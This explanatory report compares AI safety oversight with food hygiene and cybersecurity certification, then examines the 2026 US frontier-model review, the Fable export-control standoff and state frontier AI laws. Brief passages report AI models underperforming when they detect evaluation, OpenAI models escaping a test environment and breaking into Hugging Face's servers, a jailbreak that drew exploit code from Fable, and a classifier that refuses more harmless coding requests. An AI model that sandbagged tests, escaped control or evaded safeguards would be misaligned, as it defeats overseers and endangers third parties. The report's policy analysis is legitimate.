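# Who sets and who checks AI safety standards when the standards are vague or unpublished

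## What a safety standard, an inspection and a certificate are

An AI safety standard states what an AI model, or the company that develops it, must do or achieve to count as acceptably safe. It can be a law, a technical document, a code of practice or a company's own written plan. For most of the field's history, AI companies decided for themselves how to test a model and when to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that risk management in the industry was still largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes were starting to require parts of it. Governments have begun to review, certify and restrict frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time), often without publishing what a model must achieve to pass. Anyone relying on the result then has to ask who set the standard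 and who checked it.

For decades, people have asked who sets and who checks the standards for kitchens, aircraft and payment terminals, and the compliance systems in those industries have much the same parts.

### The parts of a compliance system

Checking whether a product meets a standard is called conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a series of steps. Somebody specifies requirements, an assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing, and somebody decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements. If it does, somebody issues a formal statement saying so. Repeat checks help show that the statement is still valid over time. Safety regulation adds a consequence for failing.

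A food hygiene inspection shows all of these parts clearly. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, local councils rate cafés, shops and other food businesses from 0 to 5 under a common scheme. The standard is food hygiene law. According to the Food Standards Agency's *How food hygiene ratings work*, a council officer visits the business and checks how it handles food, the condition of its premises, and how its management keeps food safe.

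The pass mark turns those observations into a result. The officer gives each of the three areas a penalty score, where 0 is excellent and 25 (or 30, for management) means an almost total failure to comply. The officer then converts the scores into a rating, using tables that the Food Standards Agency publishes. A café gets the top rating if its total is 15 or less and no single score is above 5. Most of the lower ratings also limit both the total and the worst single score, so a café with scores of 5, 5 and 20 gets a 1, although its total of 30 would otherwise give it a 3. The scheme therefore has five pass marks, one for each rating above 0.

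A café's rating must be based on evidence from an officer's visit. The scheme rules out self-assessment, meaning a company's own judgement that it complies, so a café cannot earn a rating by filling in a questionnaire. The officer considers the café's written safety procedures and records as well as the conditions seen during the visit. The rating reflects only what the officer found at that inspection. Six months can pass before the next one at the riskiest businesses, and two years or more at the safer ones.

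The assessor in this example is a public official. Other systems use private firms or nonprofit bodies, or split the job. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an AI audit into three steps, which different bodies can carry out: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found public bodies more heavily involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risk was uncertain, and where checking was costly or exposed sensitive information. In aviation, public authorities take part in every step. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors. The study did not measure which arrangement works better.

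The café receives the decision and the reasons for it in writing within 14 days, and a sticker displays the rating. The sticker is a simple certificate, which is a formal statement by an assessor or authority that somebody has met a standard. In other fields, certificates have names such as "authorisation" or "audit opinion". Consequences get more serious as the scores rise. The café gets a written report for small faults and probably a warning letter for more serious ones. If food may be unsafe, the officer can stop part of the business or close it until it is safe to reopen.

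### Outcomes, processes and a company's own plan

Standards can specify a result or the way to achieve it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe. An outcome standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test to check it, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. If the standard instead requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, a steel pipe fails however strong it is. Carnahan and Phelps recommend outcome standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. However, these standards depend on a test that actually measures the outcome.

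A process standard prescribes steps, such as running certain tests before release or keeping certain records. Inspectors can check steps even when nobody can measure the result, but the steps may not suit every company. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* reports legal scholar Cary Coglianese's view that rules requiring exact actions suit problems that are fairly stable and shared across companies.

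Where hazards vary or keep changing, regulators can delegate part of their job to firms. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes rules that require each firm to set up its own system for identifying, ranking and reducing its safety risks. Some people call these rules "performance-based", which is misleading because they require a procedure but don't specify the result. *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of the approach, lists older names for it, including "mandated self-regulation".

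The loosest standard requires only that a company write a plan and follow it. Many frontier AI companies already have such plans, called safety frameworks, which set out how they will measure dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they will then apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. An inspector who holds a company to its own plan can catch a broken promise, but a company that promised little will pass easily. Cafés write their own safety procedures too, but the council officer also judges whether those procedures are good enough for the business before checking the fridge.

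### Vague standards and unpublished standards

A vague standard is public, but people can read it in several ways. The hygiene scheme is vague in places. An officer who finds lapses in food handling has to decide whether they amount to "some major non-compliance", which scores 15, or to faults that are not significant, which score 10. For a café that scores 5 in each of the other two areas, that judgement decides whether its rating is 2 or 4. The Food Standards Agency limits disagreement by publishing long descriptions of what each score looks like in practice, which the café's owner can read and use to dispute a score.

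Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished standard is precise. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes how card schemes such as Visa and MasterCard ran their own certification of payment systems and published neither the process nor the results. When customers disputed transactions on their accounts, banks asked courts to rely on the certification as evidence but often withheld the reports. The customer's expert then had nothing to examine and could not tell what had satisfied the certifier.

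Some standards are available only to people who pay for them. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, put the price of the technical standards that people had cited in comments to the agency at more than $1,700.

A test can also be only partly secret. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its owner can keep the tasks secret while publishing what the benchmark covers and the passing score, as schools do with exams. A company then cannot train its model on the answers, but outsiders still know what passing requires.

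### Fixed and norm-based grading

Under fixed grading, an inspector judges a company against a pass mark that does not depend on what other companies do. The hygiene scheme works this way, so every café on a street could earn a 5, or every one a 0. Any business should be able to reach the top rating, because it requires basic compliance with the law.

Under norm-based grading, the inspector judges a company against the usual practice of its industry, so the pass mark changes when that practice changes. A company can start failing without having changed anything, because most others now test more thoroughly, and a whole industry can pass while skipping the same precaution. Norm-based grading appeals to regulators because they can begin inspecting without first setting a numerical threshold. The risk that companies lower the standard together is probably greatest in a small industry under competitive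 pressure, where the norm is the practice of a few firms.

Industry practice can feed into fixed grading if somebody outside the industry controls how it is used. The hygiene tables refer to industry guides to good practice, but only those the regulator has formally recognised, so cafés cannot lower the standard by all becoming less careful. Manheim, Martin and colleagues point out in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that nuclear power, medicines and financial accounting each have an independent body to ensure that standards are more than "merely common industry practices", and argue that AI auditing needs one too.

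The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some AI companies define their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. By that measure, each risky release by a competitor makes the next one easier to justify. Proposals for outside auditing do not remove this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge a developer against its own stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where the regulations set no numerical threshold, auditors would rely mainly on company policies and industry best practice, and the industry does much to shape both.

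### Why AI safety has no settled pass marks

Fixed grading needs a pass mark that people trust, and AI safety has few candidates, partly because AI changes faster than rules and standards can be written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Formal technical standards from the main international bodies take roughly three years from first proposal to publication, according to NTIA. Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit standard fit for ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023, after changes to the underlying models and the addition of image features. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit's conclusions about a single system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and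 the software around it.

Tests run before a model's release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". In one study it describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so both kinds could have passed a test based on those benchmarks. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. When the report appeared in February 2026, computer scientists could not yet offer robust assurances of that kind about specific harmful behaviours in AI systems.

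The companies being tested also hold most of the knowledge needed to set a pass mark. Developers know what data a model was trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Brundage and colleagues point out that governments struggle to build and retain the necessary expertise. A regulator that wants to set a pass mark will therefore probably need help from the companies that have to meet it.

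Even with better tests, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards bodies hesitate to settle such policy questions, according to NTIA, and some of their standards describe how to measure a risk without setting a limit on it. Complying with such a standard does not show that a company has managed the risk acceptably. In practice, developers have decided for themselves how much risk to accept, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating those decisions before release.

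### The comparison with cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has faced similar difficulties for longer. Attackers change their methods, so a product that was secure last year may not be secure now, and important flaws can go unnoticed. The field also has decades of experience with certificates, which Murdoch and colleagues trace back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense on protecting classified information in shared computers. That report led to a government rulebook, the Orange Book, under which the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Under later schemes, such as Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to test its product, and a government body grants the certificate.

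Researchers regularly found flaws in certified products. The IBM 4758, a device that guards banks' encryption keys, earned the highest level under FIPS-140, a standard for encryption equipment. The evaluators examined its tamper-resistant hardware and core software, and the certificate was accurate about those. They did not examine the part that banks cared about, a separate IBM program that controlled what users could do with the keys. An attacker could extract the keys through that program.

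The Ingenico i3300 card-payment terminal is a worse example. It was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but a criminal could capture customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the casing and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and they were refused the report. It later emerged that no government body with the power to issue Common Criteria certificates had taken part.

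Unlike payment terminals, AI models can identify a task as a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they are increasingly likely to do so, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Anyone assessing an AI model therefore has to doubt the evidence even when the test is well designed and the company is honest.

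The same questions apply to any of these systems, whether they cover cafés, payment terminals or frontier models: who wrote the standard, what it requires, who is allowed to read it, who checks that it is met, who pays the checker, and what happens after a failure.

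## The United States' unpublished review of frontier models

The US government has a process for testing some frontier models before their developers release them, but it has published neither the tests nor the rules for acting on the results. The process comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. That April, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking. The left-leaning Center for American Progress traces the order to that announcement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

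### What the order sets up

The Federal Register has the full text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to build the review. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which evaluated computer products under the Orange Book decades ago. Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments must consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

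The agencies' first task is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but are not required to.

The second task is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity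 of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no conditions for the wider release that follows.

The threshold measures how good a model is at hacking, not how safe it is, and crossing it leads to scrutiny rather than rejection. Section 3 does not specify how well a model's safeguards must work. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be designated unless it was also good at hacking.

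The order provides no remedy if a covered model looks dangerous, and no appeal for a developer that disputes a designation. Under Section 5(c), it creates no rights enforceable in court. Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

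That disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorises. Agencies keep the powers that other laws give them, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. A government can therefore run a voluntary review and still use other laws to remove a model from the market.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers do not participate, the criteria are too narrow or the review period is too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

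### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of one new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

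According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit over the framework, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Commerce had never used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis is open to doubt. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the export rules a "strained fit" and notes that in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

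Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the models returned. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

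This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. Without a published standard for passing, outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because they cannot tell which rule the government applied or whether it had one. Anthropic argued that if any jailbreak were enough to fail a model, no developer could release any model, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. If a model fails only when a jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable should have passed.

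Anthropic's cooperation before the launch had not protected it. The company says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let Mythos return first, on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it went to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that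 officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean almost anything. The 99% figure is more exact, but it covers only one technique, and Anthropic did not tie it to any government-required minimum.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Anthropic will therefore pay for part of its own review.

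Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and this scale could supply one. However, it would grade the same companies that are writing it. The first score also depends on what other tools can do, so the same jailbreak will look less serious as rival models get better at hacking.

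While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit the launch of another model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

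The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, more than three weeks before the framework that the executive order had called for was complete. Officials were already restricting and approving releases while they were still writing the rules.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official declined to tell reporters what was in it. The official acknowledged that its contents were unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

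*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would see the framework's details. White House staff went through it with industry on 4 August, while uninvited companies had to guess at its contents. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

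Even the framework's coverage is uncertain. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes it as a review of models whose developers do not release their code. Axios' sources said open-source models came up at the August meetings, without explaining how. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the models covered among the things the public did not know.

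Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access to models, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group sued four agencies on 1 September and narrowed its request that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides also reached an agreement in September.

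On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It sent Protect Democracy an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the entries:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; privileged government communications |
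| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in August, because the national security exemption protects only classified information. The government also offered the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. A president's order cannot by itself give agencies powers that Congress has not given them, so the draft may not show what legal authority the framework has, even if a court releases it.

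The index shows that on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials began telling companies which partners they had cleared. They were still doing so in mid-September, so the review was in use, whatever its rules were. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November, and no ruling or release appears to have followed by early December.

The White House has also sought promises from developers. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

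### What CAISI tests and publishes

The Commerce Department already had a body that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The early agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

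CAISI has published detailed results for some models. In late 2024, under its old name, it released joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These reports show what the evaluators tried and how the models scored, but they did not set a minimum score.

CAISI's verdict on Fable was much less informative. Anthropic announced that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement gave no CAISI scores, and Anthropic had an interest in repeating the praise. If the researchers meant that Fable's safeguards were stronger than other companies', they were using norm-based grading, and the safeguards could still have been too weak for a model with Fable's abilities. By Anthropic's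 account, one part of the Commerce Department praised safeguards that another part had found worrying enough to justify an export ban.

The executive order gives CAISI no decisions to make. NIST only consults on the benchmark, and the NSA's director makes the final decision. Some of the people with the most experience publishing AI evaluations therefore have a minor role in this process, and its evaluations are not published.

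### Which parts need to be secret

The government has good reasons to hide some of its work. Keeping test items secret stops developers from training on the answers, which could happen even by accident because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Publishing cyber tests could also reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed, and a collection of test items could show which systems the NSA thinks are easiest to attack.

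These reasons justify keeping the test items secret, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the criteria, which describe what the tests measure. A criterion might be whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Publishing it would help attackers little, because the order already shows that the government is worried about hacking. Tech Policy Press compares the review with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

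Whether to publish the threshold for a covered frontier model is harder to decide. A developer that knew the threshold could weaken its model just enough to stay below it, or train the model to underperform when it detects a test. An exact figure might also reveal how severe an attack US officials think their systems can withstand. However, a developer that submits several models will learn roughly where the threshold is from the government's answers, so secrecy mainly hides it from newcomers and the public.

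Under chip export rules, the government uses public measurements, such as processor speed, to decide which chips need a closer look. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a similar public screen for AI models, based on their computing power or capabilities, while the detailed tests stay classified. This compromise would at least let developers know whether to expect a review. But a screen that measured only computing power could miss a small model that had become very good at hacking.

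Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure: who decides, how they choose trusted partners, what happens after a bad result and how a developer can object. Keeping the framework from the public does not stop developers from gaming it, because the participating developers have already read it. The names of trusted partners may deserve protection, since an attacker could target a company with early access to a powerful model, but that does not justify hiding the criteria for choosing them. The seven-page framework might contain sensitive details as well as procedure, but the government has not released even a redacted version.

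Secrecy also makes mistakes in the review harder to find. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that the researchers now working on this problem cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. The government may be duplicating their work or may have missed the problem.

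### Objections from the left and the right

Critics with very different politics have described the review as a licensing system in disguise. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was not really voluntary. It also warns that a president could use secret criteria to reward friends and punish enemies. In one of its hypothetical examples, an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but denies it to the Democrats.

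On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had made the same argument when Trump signed the order, and saw the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order an imperfect step in the right direction. But he also thought that the missing criteria for covered models, and the government's role in choosing partners, gave officials broad discretion that they could use against companies.

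Anthropic's history with the administration gives this worry some basis. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the directive "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but a published standard would have given the government a way to show that it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

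The administration has a case for acting quickly. A model that can find and exploit software flaws might do serious harm before Congress passes a law, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. The James Madison Institute prefers CAISI's voluntary testing, which it thinks can meet the government's goals without coercion. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and technically grounded. Several bills in Congress would replace the framework with a statutory system.

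### A separate assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes keeping the classified benchmark but changing who runs the tests. It objects that the NSA both helps to write the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, no qualified outsider can catch it. A model might be delayed for no good reason, or a dangerous one might escape review. Developers also cannot check whether the government treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

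Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are research institutions, usually run by universities or nonprofits, that work under long-term agreements with government agencies. The memo names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they could not take money from the developers whose models they assess.

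The agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a centre, which would test it on isolated computers and keep full logs. The centre would then send the government a classified report with one of three findings for each standard: above the threshold, not above it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would make the final decision, with the centre's evidence on file. The memo compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, where outside assessors gather evidence and agency officials decide.

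In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the centres would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. They would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so the running costs would be between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. The memo presents these figures as a starting point, because the centres' staffing is not public. An extra assessor would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model. The memo still recommends the centres over CAISI, on the grounds that CAISI may not have the money or staff to complete enough evaluations within that limit.

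The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund and assign their work. A centre that depends on the department for most of its income may hesitate to contradict it. Liu accepts that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but considers them a significant improvement on having the NSA check its own standard. That seems right for technical errors, but outsiders would still have to take the result on trust, because both the benchmark and the centre's report would be classified.

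Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a federally funded centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would, among other things, measure AI models and develop benchmarks for international standards. Using it for the frontier review would make the tester more independent of the NSA, but the government would have to set it up first.

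Liu's memo does call for publication in one area, the criteria for trusted partners. NIST would consult the public before publishing them, at a cost of about $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year for updates. An applicant might have to show that it protects critical infrastructure, can keep a model secure, would log its use, and would produce a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage. A business relationship with the developer would not be enough. The memo cites an earlier CISA partnership with industry that never published clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told the agency to explain how others could join.

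The memo recommended that the government publish the criteria before choosing its first partners. The memo appeared on 9 October, more than three months after officials began clearing partners.

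## California and New York: companies held to their own safety plans

California and New York have taken almost the opposite approach from the federal government's. Their laws and most of the documents those laws require are public, but each company writes the standard it must meet.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has the full text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced it with a text modelled on California's, which she signed in March 2026. This version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January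 2027. It specifies which documents a company must publish but not how safe a model must be.

### What the two laws require

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

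The laws deal only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of separate people would not count.

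A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must also describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. Other topics include outside assessors, the security of model weights, incidents, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

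Neither law sets a numerical requirement for any of the ten topics, and each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. Even the clause on best practice does not require a company to meet it. California requires a description of how the company "approaches" the matter, and New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" it. Neither law names a particular standard or specifies who decides when an industry has reached a consensus.

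Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It also sends the state summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, and these are exempt from public records requests. The public can therefore read the standard and a summary of the results, but might not see the evidence.

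A company can also change its framework without an official's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under these laws, a company can therefore avoid a penalty for breaking a commitment by withdrawing the commitment first.

### Who enforces them

Neither law provides for routine inspections. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will share the cost. The office can write rules and ask for more reporting, while the Attorney General brings the main lawsuits.

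California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can face these penalties for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident or making a materially misleading statement about its risks. Both laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

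An Attorney General also has to find out about a violation. Without inspectors, a state may get its best evidence from employees. California forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. New York's RAISE Act has no such provisions.

### The missing audits

Neither state requires an outside audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms. Developers must describe their use of third parties, but the laws set no minimum for that use.

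California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Advocates kept pushing for audits, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act both ended up without the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped its version after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

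Illinois has since added a third-party audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement. Virginia has told officials to study the idea. A New York senator introduced a bill in May 2026 to add third-party verification in that state, and Smith Moses (2026) lists it as referred to committee.

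The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses most of California's definitions and the same ten topics. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish the audit report, with any redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

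| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

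The Illinois audit ends reliance on self-assessment, but the company still writes the standard. An auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework was good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports yearly audits but calls for them to be based on "a set of common standards". Without such standards, two auditors could reach the same favourable finding about companies that had promised very different things.

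### A second plan for the regulator

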